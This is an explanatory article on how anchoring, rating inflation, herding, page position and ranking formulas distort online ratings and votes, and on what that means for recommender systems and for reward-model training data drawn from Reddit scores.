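Viewers who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22 stars. Those who saw a high prediction before the episode rated it 0.70 stars higher on average than those who saw a low one, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The effect was about as strong when the prediction appeared after the episode, so it probably changed how people answered the question rather than how much they enjoyed the programme. When the system sounded unreliable, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, which could be due to chance.

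The second experiment used real predictions. A recommender chose a programme for each of 197 people and predicted how they would rate it. The researchers showed each person the prediction unchanged, raised by 1.5 points, lowered by 1.5 points or not at all. On average, people who saw the raised number rated their programme 0.40 stars above the true prediction, and those who saw the lowered number rated theirs 0.12 below it. The difference between these two groups was 0.53 standard deviations. Showing the unaltered prediction made no detectable difference to the average rating compared with showing none.

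In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions that the researchers had shifted by various amounts. Ratings moved about 0.35 points for every point of shift, whether the shift was up or down. The later journal article, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), also concludes that the effect is linear and depends on how reliable people think the system is.

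Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a system predicts four stars for a film that a user would have given three. If a natural error influences the rating as strongly as the artificial shifts did, the user gives 3.35. The measured error is then 0.65 stars instead of 1, and the system records 3.35 as evidence of the user's taste. If the system overrates the film for everyone, all the ratings move upwards, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias. A site can prevent anchoring by its own predictions by hiding them until the user has voted, though other people's visible votes can also influence a rating.

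### When nearly everyone gets five stars

Raters' generosity can also change over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. About 82% of employers left feedback at the end of a job, so missing votes were a much smaller problem there than in most systems. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

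The work might have improved, so the researchers looked for other evidence of what employers thought. For ten months, the platform had also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers could see. Private ratings fell during that time, while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% gave at least four stars publicly.

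The researchers also trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The text became more positive, but this accounted for less than half of the rise in stars over six years. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

Filippas and colleagues attribute rating inflation to employers' reluctance to give bad ratings. A worker who receives one may complain or stop cooperating, and many employers do not want to damage someone's prospects. As high ratings become normal, a three-star rating harms a worker more than it used to, so employers become more reluctant to give one and the average rises again.

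The researchers tested part of this explanation using a change on the platform, which began to publish private ratings as averages over batches of jobs so that workers usually could not tell who had given which score. Private ratings immediately began to rise, although the written reviews changed little. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so concern for the workers is the likelier cause. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where people rate products or restaurants, because the relationship is less personal.

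When most scores are the same, it takes many more ratings to tell workers apart. Suppose a good worker satisfies 90% of clients and a mediocre one satisfies 60%. If only satisfied clients give five stars, the gap exceeds the usual 95% margin of error after about 14 ratings each. If four fifths of the dissatisfied clients also give five stars, out of kindness, the workers' five-star shares become 98% and 92%, and separating them takes about 100 ratings each. Old and new scores also stop being comparable. A worker whose average includes ratings from 2007 will look worse than an equally good newcomer, unless the site gives more prominence to recent scores, as this one did.

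The few low ratings that remain are still informative. In the example, the mediocre worker is four times as likely as the good one to get less than five stars, both before the inflation (40% compared with 10%) and after it (8% compared with 2%). Filippas and colleagues note that the median seller on eBay has 100% positive feedback. Even so, when Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of buyers' rating decisions to eBay data, the model could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions. Someone who understands how people came to give their ratings can therefore learn a good deal from scores that bunch at the top, but a buyer who only glances at the average will learn much less.

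### Raters can judge only what they can check

An item's accuracy or safety affects its rating only as far as raters notice it. Parents can tell whether a child's car seat is easy to fit, for example, but not how well it would protect the child in a crash. If no buyer can see a weakness, more ratings will not reveal it, even if they are all honest. Similarly, someone who votes on a link without opening it can judge only the headline, and people who ask a chatbot about something they don't know often cannot judge the answer.

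*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examines what can happen when small language models learn from such verdicts. The models worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. It compared several judges over 127 runs, the longest of which simulated a year. All the users were simulated.

In most of the runs, the model shopped in a simulated online store for users who knew whether they had received the right product. Before any training, the model scored about 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of test tasks. The table shows the average score after 14 days.

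| How the system chose which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| No training | 14 |

Users' verdicts helped in three of the five runs, which reached scores of 54 to 61, while the other two stayed at 14 to 19. Users rarely gave clear praise, so no run learned from more than seven attempts in two weeks, but all of those attempts had actually succeeded. The model that judged itself improved to 55 by day 7, then lost about half of that score. In the year-long runs, a version that judged itself but could also read the user's comments peaked at 52 and ended at 5, while one trained on the true outcome ended at 61.

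These scores mostly measure whether the model completes a purchase, which is a simple skill. The model did so in 19% of the test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes. The products it bought matched the requests no better than before. A few correct examples may be enough to teach a model to press the buy button, but harder skills could need many more.

Kongsilp then made the shoppers more realistic, so that some thanked the assistant after a failure and left. A separate model used the shoppers' reactions to classify each attempt as a success or failure. It misclassified some of these polite exits as successes, and three of the five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each of those three runs had learned from between one and three failed attempts that night, when it had few other examples.

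An improved version of the reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict. With it, four of the five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of what they learned came from failed attempts. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more for the model trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline.

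Reading reactions more carefully could not help when users were mistaken. In a simulated customer-service test, the model had to change bookings and orders in a database that the customer could not see. Customers often sincerely thanked the model for work it had not done properly. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but only 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded.

In three runs of the larger model, the share of airline tasks completed fell from 25% to 2% over 30 days of learning from customers' reactions. Learning from true outcomes raised it from 28% to 35%. But the model that learned from true outcomes got worse across all the test tasks, falling from 23% to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of its successes came from airline tasks and it learned little about anything else.

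Before this training, airline customers were more likely to give clear approval after a failure (30%) than after a success (6%), possibly because the correct response to some requests was to refuse them. Customers, like the users of Meta's chatbot, seldom express approval of a justified refusal. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and otherwise from later events, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking.

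## Votes follow earlier votes and page position

Combining many people's votes works best when each person judges independently, because individual errors then tend to cancel out. But on most sites, people can see an item's current score before they vote, and they see the items at the top of the page first. Both the visible score and the page order help items that are already ahead collect more votes.

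Herding changes what Stoddard's model calls q_i, the chance that someone who looks at an item votes for it. Position bias changes p_j, the chance that someone looks at the item's position. Suppose 1,000 people open a page, 20% of them look at a certain comment, and 5% of those upvote it. The comment gets 10 votes. If a higher score makes viewers a third more likely to upvote, it gets about 13. If the higher score instead moves the comment to a position where 30% of people look, it gets 15, even though viewers are no more likely to upvote it.

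The two effects also need different remedies. Hiding scores prevents herding and shuffling the order of items prevents position bias, but neither does both.

### Experiments with one random vote

A comment with a good early score usually ends with a good final score. This may be because voters follow earlier votes (herding), or because a good comment attracts upvotes both early and late. Researchers can separate the two explanations by adding an early vote to randomly chosen comments.

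In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor describe an experiment they ran on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 new comments a single upvote, gave others a single downvote and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with an added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. Later voters did not correct for the added upvotes by downvoting these comments more often than the others, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Meta*, a forum post about voting systems. The comments with an added upvote ended with scores 25% higher on average.

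The 25% rise in average score amounts to less than one point. UPI (2013) reported that users cast 308,515 votes on the comments, or about three per comment, so the average score could be no higher than about three.

False downvotes had no clear effect on final scores. MIT News reported that they attracted more downvotes, but also extra upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the corrections outweighed the herding. Herding after upvotes appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

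An early vote can raise the final score by changing people's opinions or by drawing more people to vote. When most votes are upvotes, higher turnout alone raises the score. If ten more people vote and eight of them vote up, the score rises by six. Taylor (2013) writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the false votes increased turnout, but that there was little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. The share of upvotes also changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

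*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports similar experiments, run on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, the researchers' programs picked a new post and a new comment and randomly gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The vote came after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the programs recorded the final scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes.

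| Items | Average final score after a random upvote | Average final score after a random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | 25% higher | No clear change |
| Reddit posts | 11.02% higher | 5.15% lower |
| Reddit comments | No clear change | 37.4% lower |

The random votes also affected which items became very popular. Posts with a random upvote were 24.6% more likely than untouched posts to reach a score of 2,000, and comments with a random downvote were 46.6% less likely to.

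The Reddit averages depend heavily on a few very popular items, since most posts ended with a score of 2 or less while some reached thousands. Tests that compared the whole range of scores, rather than the averages, found a difference between upvoted and untouched comments. An early upvote on a comment may therefore have a small effect that the average doesn't show.

The result for downvoted comments is also less reliable than the results for posts. The three treatments should have been equally common, but 35,704 comments received an upvote, 31,830 a downvote and 28,952 neither. Chance would almost never produce groups this uneven. Comments in the three groups may have dropped out of the data at different rates, which could have distorted the comparison. The groups of posts were nearly equal in size.

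Downvotes seem to have done lasting harm on Reddit but not on the news site, probably because Reddit ranks by votes, whereas the news site listed comments by recency. A downvote on the news site didn't move a comment, so people who disagreed with the downvote could still see the comment and respond. On Reddit, a downvote also moves an item down the page, where fewer people can see it and counter the downvote. In long discussions, Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, and Glenski and Weninger suggest that one downvote was sometimes enough to hide a comment.

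Friends may also explain part of the difference. Users of the news site could name other users as friends, and the sociologist Duncan Watts, commenting on the study, attributed the corrections to these friends. Such friendships were rare on Reddit, where more than 99.9% of the comments that Glenski and Weninger examined replied to someone the writer had never replied to before.

The Reddit experiments therefore measure herding and position bias together, while the news-site experiment comes closer to measuring herding alone. Glenski and Weninger believe most of the gain for upvoted posts came from better placement. They did not record the comments' positions on the page, so they could not test whether placement also explained the results for comments.

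Simulated readers may be a poor substitute for real ones in experiments on how early votes affect later ones. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a test in which a language model simulated a series of readers who could each see a comment's score. The model had information that an early upvote should lead to more upvotes, but its simulated readers upvoted every comment, whether the first vote was up, down or absent.

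### The same product on two rating sites

*When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey and West, 2018) used a natural experiment to look for herding, without adding any false votes. It compared ratings on BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, two websites where people rate beers from 1 to 5. Some beers got a very high first rating on one site and a very low first rating on the other. If that difference is due to luck, comparing the beer's later ratings on the two sites shows the effect of the first rating.

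The researchers matched beers across the sites by brewery, name and alcohol content. They also adjusted for how each site's users rated beers in each year, since BeerAdvocate users were more generous. For 254 beers with at least five ratings on each site, the first rating was in the top 15% on one site and the bottom 15% on the other. The second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site where the first had been high.

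Unlike on the news site, people did not correct low ratings. When a beer's first rating was low on one site and middling on the other, its second rating was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the site where the first had been low.

The effect also seemed to last. Among beers with at least 20 ratings, the long-term average was 0.28 standard deviations higher on the site with the high first rating. Part of this difference arises because the average includes the first rating. If ratings follow a bell curve, the two first ratings were about three standard deviations apart, which by itself moves an average of 20 ratings by 0.15 standard deviations. This direct contribution is smaller for beers with hundreds of ratings.

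The study's main weakness is that users of the two sites may have different tastes in beer. About 74% of BeerAdvocate's users were American, compared with 38% of RateBeer's. If Americans like a beer more than other drinkers do, both its first and later ratings will tend to be higher on BeerAdvocate, even without herding. Lederrey and West checked that high first ratings were spread fairly evenly between the sites for the most common styles and countries. But the group with the most extreme differences had only a few beers of each style, so this check was weak where the effect was largest.

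The way the gap shrank gives some reason to suspect that raters differed in taste. A gap of half a standard deviation at the second rating means people moved about a sixth of the way towards the first rating. If later raters had moved towards the running average at the same rate, the gap would have fallen to about 0.17 standard deviations by the fifth rating, because other ratings diluted the first. It was about 0.33. Raters may have followed individual reviews as well as the average, but lasting differences in taste would produce the same pattern.

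### When an average corrects itself

Whether herding permanently distorts an average depends on who follows the crowd. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model each rating as a mixture of the rater's own opinion and the average on display:

$$F_i = w_i\,m + (1-w_i)\,o_i$$

Here o_i is the rating that person i would give without seeing any others, m is the average on display, and w_i is the weight that person i gives it, from 0 to 1. If the weights don't depend on m, then after many ratings the average settles at

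$$m^* = \mu - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,o)}{1-E[w]}$$

where μ is the average of everyone's own opinions, E[w] is the average weight, and Cov(w, o) is the covariance, which measures whether people with higher opinions also give more weight to the crowd. If the two are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the average eventually reaches μ. A few false early ratings then do no permanent harm, even if everyone herds to some extent.

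Suppose half the users of a product think it deserves 5 stars and always rate it that way. The other half think it deserves 2 stars, but they dislike being harsh, so they raise their ratings 60% of the way towards the displayed average. The average of users' actual opinions is 3.5 stars, but the displayed average settles at about 4.1, however many people vote. This distortion can also put products in the wrong order, because users may follow the crowd more for some products than for others.

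Early ratings can permanently affect the average if people defer to it more when it is far from their own opinion, perhaps because they assume their experience was unusual. In an extreme case, half the users would give 1 star and half would give 5, but anyone whose opinion is more than 2 stars from the average copies the average instead. If the first rating is 5, everyone who would have given 1 star gives 5, so the average stays at 5; it likewise stays at 1 if the first rating is 1. Kontalexi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when people give less weight to an average the further it is from their own view.

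The model does not show which kind of herding is more common on real sites. The news-site experiment suggests that people respond differently to positive and negative signals, but the model gives each person a single weight for both. Lederrey and West propose hiding a product's ratings until it has ten. The first ten people would rate independently, and the eleventh would see an average that depends much less on luck. This would prevent a first rating that is high or low by chance from steering later ones, but it would not remove the bias in the reluctant-critics example, because later ratings would still follow the average.

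### Higher positions attract more attention

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of position with 585 American Reddit users. Each participant saw three screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, with ten posts in each, and chose one to three posts from each screenshot that they would like to read. The researchers rotated the posts so that the same post appeared at the top for some people and further down for others, while its neighbours stayed nearly the same. Only some participants could see the numbers of upvotes and comments.

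Participants' odds of choosing a post were about 40% lower when it was in the bottom half of the screenshot than when it was at the top. They chose the top post about 36% of the time and each post in positions 6 to 10 about 23% of the time. Only 27 participants said that position had influenced their choices.

Participants also rated six posts from each screenshot for relevance, trustworthiness and quality, and these ratings did not differ significantly by position. In Stoddard's terms, position changed p_j, because fewer people read posts lower on the page, but it did not change q_i.

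Showing the vote and comment counts had no significant effect on which posts people chose, but the study could not rule out a fairly large one. The estimate was a 14% increase in the odds, with a range from a 23% decrease to a 63% increase. All the posts were already popular, so their counts may not have helped people choose among them. Participants chose what to read but did not vote, so these results don't contradict the news-site experiment.

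Position can matter much more on a whole site than in a ten-post screenshot. Hacker News shows 30 articles per page, and few people go beyond the first page. Stoddard looked at articles that entered its main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. The site's formula scored these articles nearly equally, so their starting positions depended mostly on what else was in the ranking at the time.

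| Page where the article first appeared | Median final score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 57 |
| Second | 5 | 20 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

The articles in this comparison started in different page positions, but herding may have later widened the gap in votes, since everyone could soon see that the first-page articles had higher scores.

### Separating herding from position in voting records

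Most researchers cannot change what a site shows, so they work from records of past votes. Herding is hard to separate from position bias in these records, because a site that sorts by votes puts the highest-scoring items at the top. Item quality is a further complication, since it affects both early and later votes.

Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram tried to solve this with instrumental variables (*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, 2019). An instrumental variable affects the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Economists, for example, have used distance to the nearest college to study whether education raises pay. Living near a college makes people more likely to attend it but is assumed to have no other effect on their earnings, so any link between distance and pay must come through education.

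Dev and colleagues applied this method to answers on three Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, which cover English, computing and mathematics. For example, they wanted to know whether people vote for an answer because its author has a good reputation. One possible instrument was the popularity of the questions the author had previously answered. Answering a popular question earns the author more reputation because more people see and vote on the answer, but it should not make the author's next answer any better.

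Ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 compared with this method, because it counted some later votes that good answers would have received anyway as an effect of the early ones. It also understated the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9, and the effect of the author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. If these results are right, studies that use ordinary regression may attribute some effects of position and quality to herding.

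The results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Researchers can check that an instrument affects the suspected cause, but not that it affects the outcome only through that cause. For instance, skilled authors may be better at finding questions that will become popular, so the popularity of past questions may also be a sign of skill.

Dev and colleagues built a joint model for early votes and position, but Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, argue that it does not isolate one from the other. Their own method uses the order in which votes arrived. It estimates the probability that a vote is positive as

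$$P(F=1 \mid R=1) = \sigma\!\left(q + a\,s + b\,\ell + \frac{c}{1+d}\right)$$

where q is the answer's quality, s reflects the share of upvotes it had at the time, ℓ is its length compared with other answers, and d is its position, with 1 at the top. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model learns q for each answer, along with the sizes of the other effects, a, b and c. It can then estimate how people would have voted if every answer had been in the same position with the same earlier votes.

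Suppose answers A and B each receive three upvotes in the same order, but A is always first on the page and B second. A simple count scores them equally, but the model gives B a higher quality because the second answer on a page is less likely to be upvoted.

The estimated effects varied widely across 120 Stack Exchange communities. Voters in mathematical communities tended to agree with the majority, perhaps because a proof is either right or wrong, while those in communities about politics and philosophy conformed less. Rankings based on the model's estimates matched the tone of users' comments and quality ratings by GPT-4o, a language model, more closely than the sites' own rankings did. These results offer some support for the model, but they don't show what users would have chosen independently. The model also relies on records of votes cast, which don't show how many people saw an answer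 and ignored it.

### How much information survives

Herding and position bias would matter less if the best items still ended up with the highest scores. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an online game. Players saw pairs of Reddit images with their titles but not their scores, and chose the one they preferred. They also guessed which had received more votes, which made the game fun. In about a week in 2017, 2,660 people made 20,674 choices, about 50 for each of 400 pairs.

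The image with the higher Reddit score won a majority of the players' choices in 68% of the pairs, with a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 50% expected by chance. The score was much more informative when the difference in scores was large. When an image from the top 5% of its forum was paired with one from the bottom half, the higher-scoring image won nearly 90% of the time. Score differences among images in the top quarter were a poor guide to the players' choices.

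The overall figure of 68% depends on which images the researchers paired. In most pairs, the two images had fairly similar scores. Only a few pairs combined a very high score with a low one, so the figure of nearly 90% is less certain. Every pair included at least one image from the top quarter, because people who tested the game complained that pairs of low-scoring images were too hard.

The players' choices are also an imperfect standard. Many players came from a forum about web games, and their tastes may have differed from those of the original voters. The players also saw the images months or years after those votes. When opinion is nearly even, 50 people are too few to identify the majority reliably. If 55% of all users prefer one image, most people in a sample of 50 will prefer it only about three times in four. Even a score that always matched the majority of all users would disagree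 with the players on some of these pairs, so Reddit scores probably contain somewhat more information than the 68% suggests.

Stoddard's 2015 study of Reddit and Hacker News is more favourable to votes. It recorded articles' votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks, then fitted this model:

$$v_{it} \sim \text{Poisson}\!\left(\exp\left(p_j + q_i + \beta_{\text{age}}\,\text{age}_{it} + \beta_{\text{score}}\log S_{it}\right)\right)$$

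The number of votes that article i receives in the ten minutes after time t, v_it, follows a Poisson distribution. Its average depends on the article's position (p_j), quality (q_i), age and current score (S_it). Because p_j and q_i are on a logarithmic scale, adding them inside the exponential is equivalent to multiplying the chances of looking and voting. The age term allows for interest that fades with time, and the score term allows for herding.

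The model can separate the effect of position from that of quality because articles change position. When an article drops from position 10 to position 40, it usually receives fewer votes, although its content is the same. Many such moves show how quickly attention declines further down the page. The model therefore gives a higher quality estimate to an article that collected ten votes at position 40 than to one that collected ten votes in the same time at position 10. For Reddit, Stoddard also adjusted the estimate for each article's shares of upvotes and downvotes.

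To check the method, Stoddard used data from the Music Lab experiment, in which some listeners saw songs ranked by downloads and others saw them in random order without the counts. The model used only the first group's behaviour to predict the second group's downloads. It predicted too few downloads overall but estimated the songs' relative popularity well.

The next table gives the rank correlation between articles' estimated quality and their final scores. A value of 1 means that quality and score rank the articles in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The last column converts the correlation into the approximate share of random pairs in which the better article has the higher score, assuming a bell-shaped distribution.

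| Site or Reddit forum | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 80% |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 78% |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 72% |
| r/pics | 0.63 | 72% |
| r/news | 0.59 | 71% |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 69% |

Stoddard had expected a weaker relationship between quality and popularity. Few mediocre articles became very popular, and few of the best ended with low scores. The result for Hacker News was particularly surprising, because readers there cannot vote a weak article off the front page. Weak articles got more views than they would have on Reddit, but those views led to few votes.

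GuessTheKarma and Stoddard's study describe their results very differently, but the results are similar. Scores put 72% of pairs in the right order in Stoddard's study and agreed with the players on 68% of pairs in GuessTheKarma. That difference is small, especially since many of the game's pairs were close. Both studies found that scores separate the best items from the worst but are unreliable for items with similar scores.

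Stoddard's correlations may also be somewhat too high. Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that produced the final scores, so good luck that the model doesn't account for will make an article seem both better and more popular. For r/news and r/pics, the full model implied that positions 200 to 300 received more views than the top 50. Stoddard removed the score term for those two forums, so their estimates do not correct for herding.

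The two studies also define independent preference slightly differently. GuessTheKarma measures which of two images most people prefer, while Stoddard's model estimates how many votes an article would get if everyone had the same chance to see it. If 10% of readers love one article enough to upvote it, but the other 90% slightly prefer a second article that only 2% would upvote, the first would win by Stoddard's measure but lose in the game. Neither study measures merit, so a false but appealing headline could do well in both. Liu and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o's ratings comes closer to measuring merit, but it relies on a language model's judgement.

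Scores can be informative even though one random vote can change them, because popular and unpopular items have very different scores. On Reddit, a typical post ended with a score of 2 or less, while some reached thousands. An 11% change can swap two posts with similar scores, but it will rarely lift a poor post above an excellent one. Glenski and colleagues suggest that sites might stop showing small differences in scores and partly randomise the order of posts.

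Items that hardly anyone saw are a bigger problem. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during Stoddard's study, but only about 1,500 reached the main ranking, and the model could not estimate the quality of the rest. Some of those were probably good. Dev and colleagues cite earlier research that found Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them.

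## How timing changes a score

A vote total keeps growing for as long as people can see an item and vote on it. With Stoddard's p for the chance that a visitor looks at a position and q for the chance that a viewer votes, the expected total for item i is

$$E[V_i] = q_i \sum_{t} n_t\,p_{j(t)}$$

where n_t is the number of people who open the page in hour t and j(t) is the item's position in that hour. The sum is the number of people who have looked at the item so far.

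Suppose two posts each have 60 votes, but one is an hour old and has been seen by 600 people, while the other is two days old and has been seen by 3,000. Viewers were five times as likely to vote for the new post (10% compared with 2%). Dividing votes by age would exaggerate the difference to 48 times (60 votes an hour compared with 1.25), because the old post has spent most of its two days where few people look.

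### Formulas that discount age

Sites that rank by votes usually correct for age with a fixed formula. The database code that Reddit published, with copyright dates of 2006 to 2014, calculates a "hot" score for each post from its P upvotes and N downvotes:

$$h = \operatorname{sgn}(P-N)\,\log_{10}\max(|P-N|,\,1) + \frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

Here t is the time of submission in seconds and t₀ is a fixed moment in December 2005. The function sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, so a post with more downvotes than upvotes loses points. Because 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net votes to score the same as one submitted 12.5 hours later.

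For example, post A went up at 8:00 and has 500 upvotes, while post B went up at 20:30 and has 50. Neither has any downvotes. The votes give A 2.70 points and B 1.70, and B gets one more point for its later submission, so their scores are equal. A post from 14:15, halfway between them, would need about 158 votes to match that score.

The logarithm gives early votes a large effect. Going from 1 net vote to 10 raises a post as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This may help explain why single random votes changed the final scores of Reddit posts.

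A post's hot score does not fall as the post gets older. As Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, points out, newer posts simply start with higher scores, which has the same effect on the order. Miller also shows that a simple model of readers leads to nearly the same formula. Readers in the model reload the page at random times, λ times per second on average, so the chance that a reader has not yet seen a story that is t seconds old is e^(−λt). A new story is worth 1 to readers who like it and −1 to those who dislike it, and an old story is worth nothing. The expected value of showing the story is then

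$$E[u] = \frac{P-N}{P+N+2}\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

If readers return every 5.4 hours on average, taking logarithms gives Reddit's formula, except that Reddit doesn't divide by P + N + 2. The omission favours posts that attract many votes of both kinds. A post with 1,100 upvotes and 1,000 downvotes gets the same hot score as an equally old post with 100 upvotes and no downvotes. With the division, the disputed post would have to be about 16 hours newer to get the same score as the other. Miller cautions that the model treats every story a reader likes as equally valuable, so it would push outstanding stories off the page too soon.

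Hacker News also published its code. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) describes a version that divides a power of the votes by a power of the age. Stoddard gives the formula as it stood in 2014, for a story with P upvotes that is T hours old:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(P-1)^{0.8}}{(T+2)^{1.8}} \times \text{penalties}$$

The site lowers the rank of stories it considers lightweight or controversial. It does not publish the details of these penalties, but they usually make little difference.

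Lemmy, open-source software for running link-sharing forums, combines features of both formulas. Its formula, described in *about ranking* (2019), takes the logarithm of the votes, as Reddit's does, and divides it by (T + 2)^1.8. The table shows how much older a post with 500 upvotes can be and still score as high as one with 50, ignoring downvotes and penalties.

| Formula | When the newer post is 1 hour old | When the newer post is 25 hours old |
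|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 12.5 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Hacker News | 5.4 hours | 49 hours |
| Lemmy | 0.9 hours | 7.7 hours |

On Reddit, the order of two posts changes only when someone votes, but on Hacker News it can change without any votes. If the two posts went up 12.5 hours apart, the newer one leads on Hacker News until it is nearly five hours old, when the older one overtakes it. The same votes can therefore put either post ahead, depending on the formula and when the posts are ranked. All three formulas reflect a site's preference for new material, and none measures how many people have seen a post.

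### Reddit's rankings since the published code

The hot formula is a poor guide to what Reddit's users see today. According to ecosyste.ms' *reddit-archive/reddit*, Reddit last updated its public code in October 2017 and has since archived it. Linux Pro Magazine's *Reddit Closing Doors to Open Source* quotes Reddit as saying that the code was playing "an increasingly small role in day to day development".

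Reddit later changed the "Best" sort of its mobile home feed, which had ranked posts by their votes, their age and the time a user spent in each community. In an announcement quoted by Social Media Today, the company said the new version used machine learning to predict what each person would enjoy, based on their votes, comments, subscriptions and other activity.

The best outside evidence on a more recent Reddit ranking comes from a study of r/popular, a feed of trending posts that was the same for everyone. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts, which stayed in the top 100 for about six hours on average. They estimated how the odds of a post still being near the top two minutes later changed when one of its features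 doubled and the others stayed the same.

| Feature that doubles | Odds of staying in the top 50 | Odds of staying in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the last ten minutes | +161% | +75% |
| Comments in the last ten minutes | +19% | +28% |
| All comments so far | +92% | +84% |
| Age | −39% | −43% |
| Upvotes minus downvotes | −48% | −57% |

Posts with more recent votes were more likely to stay on the feed, while posts with higher vote totals were more likely to leave it. When two posts are getting votes at the same rate, the one with the higher total is usually past its peak, so this result does not mean that Reddit penalised popular posts. The researchers suspect that something they did not measure, such as the strength of the competing posts, explains the result. Their models left most of the variation unexplained.

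The researchers also compared posts that had been similar until one of them received a burst of comments. Receiving more than 11 comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of moving up by about 11% and lowered its odds of moving down by about 12%. Moving up in turn increased comments by about 8%. Toxic comments and comments that moderators had removed increased at about the same rate as comments overall, and having a higher proportion of them did not clearly affect whether a post moved up or down. Comparing similar posts makes it more plausible that these effects are causal, but the researchers did not run a similar comparison for votes.

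Reddit has since moved further from a ranking that everyone shares. In December 2025, the company was reported to be phasing out r/popular as a default feed (The Express Tribune, *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds*, 2025). Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the feed mainly showed what the most active users liked. In 2026, Reddit announced the end of r/all, another site-wide feed (Slashdot, *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed*, 2026). *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the home feed now has two tabs. "For You" mixes posts from communities a user has joined with personal recommendations, and "Following" shows only the joined communities. Reddit has not published the formula behind the recommendations. As feeds become more personal, a post's vote total becomes a weaker indicator of how many people had the chance to vote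 on it.

### Early comments in training data

A ranking formula can give a new comment a better position, but it cannot add the votes of people who have already left. This is a problem when engineers use old scores as training data. If one person answers a question within ten minutes and another posts a better answer two hours later, the first answer may still have the higher score years afterwards. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to score the worse answer higher.

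The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, by Ethayarajh, Zhang, Wang and Jurafsky, uses the order of posting to avoid many of these errors. It contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, and its purpose is to train reward models. Each pair answers the same question. The dataset treats comment A as preferred to comment B only if A has the higher score and its author posted it no earlier than B. (One line of the documentation states the time condition backwards, but the description of the data fields confirms this version.)

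The reasoning follows from the formula at the start of this section. If M_A and M_B are the numbers of people who looked at each comment, then on average

$$\frac{V_A}{V_B} = \frac{q_A}{q_B}\times\frac{M_A}{M_B}$$

If one comment has more votes than another although no more people saw it, its viewers must have been more likely to vote for it. The dataset doesn't record views, so it uses posting time instead, on the assumption that a later comment has had fewer viewers.

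Suppose someone asks a question at 9:00. One answer arrives at 9:10 and ends with a score of 40, while another arrives at 11:00 and ends with 65. The rule accepts this pair and marks the later answer as preferred, since it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes.

If the scores were swapped, so that the 9:10 answer had 65 and the 11:00 answer had 40, the rule would discard the pair. The early answer may be better, but it may also have scored higher only because more people read it. If 1,300 people read it and 5% upvoted it, while 500 read the later one and 8% upvoted it, the scores would be 65 and 40 even though readers liked the later answer more.

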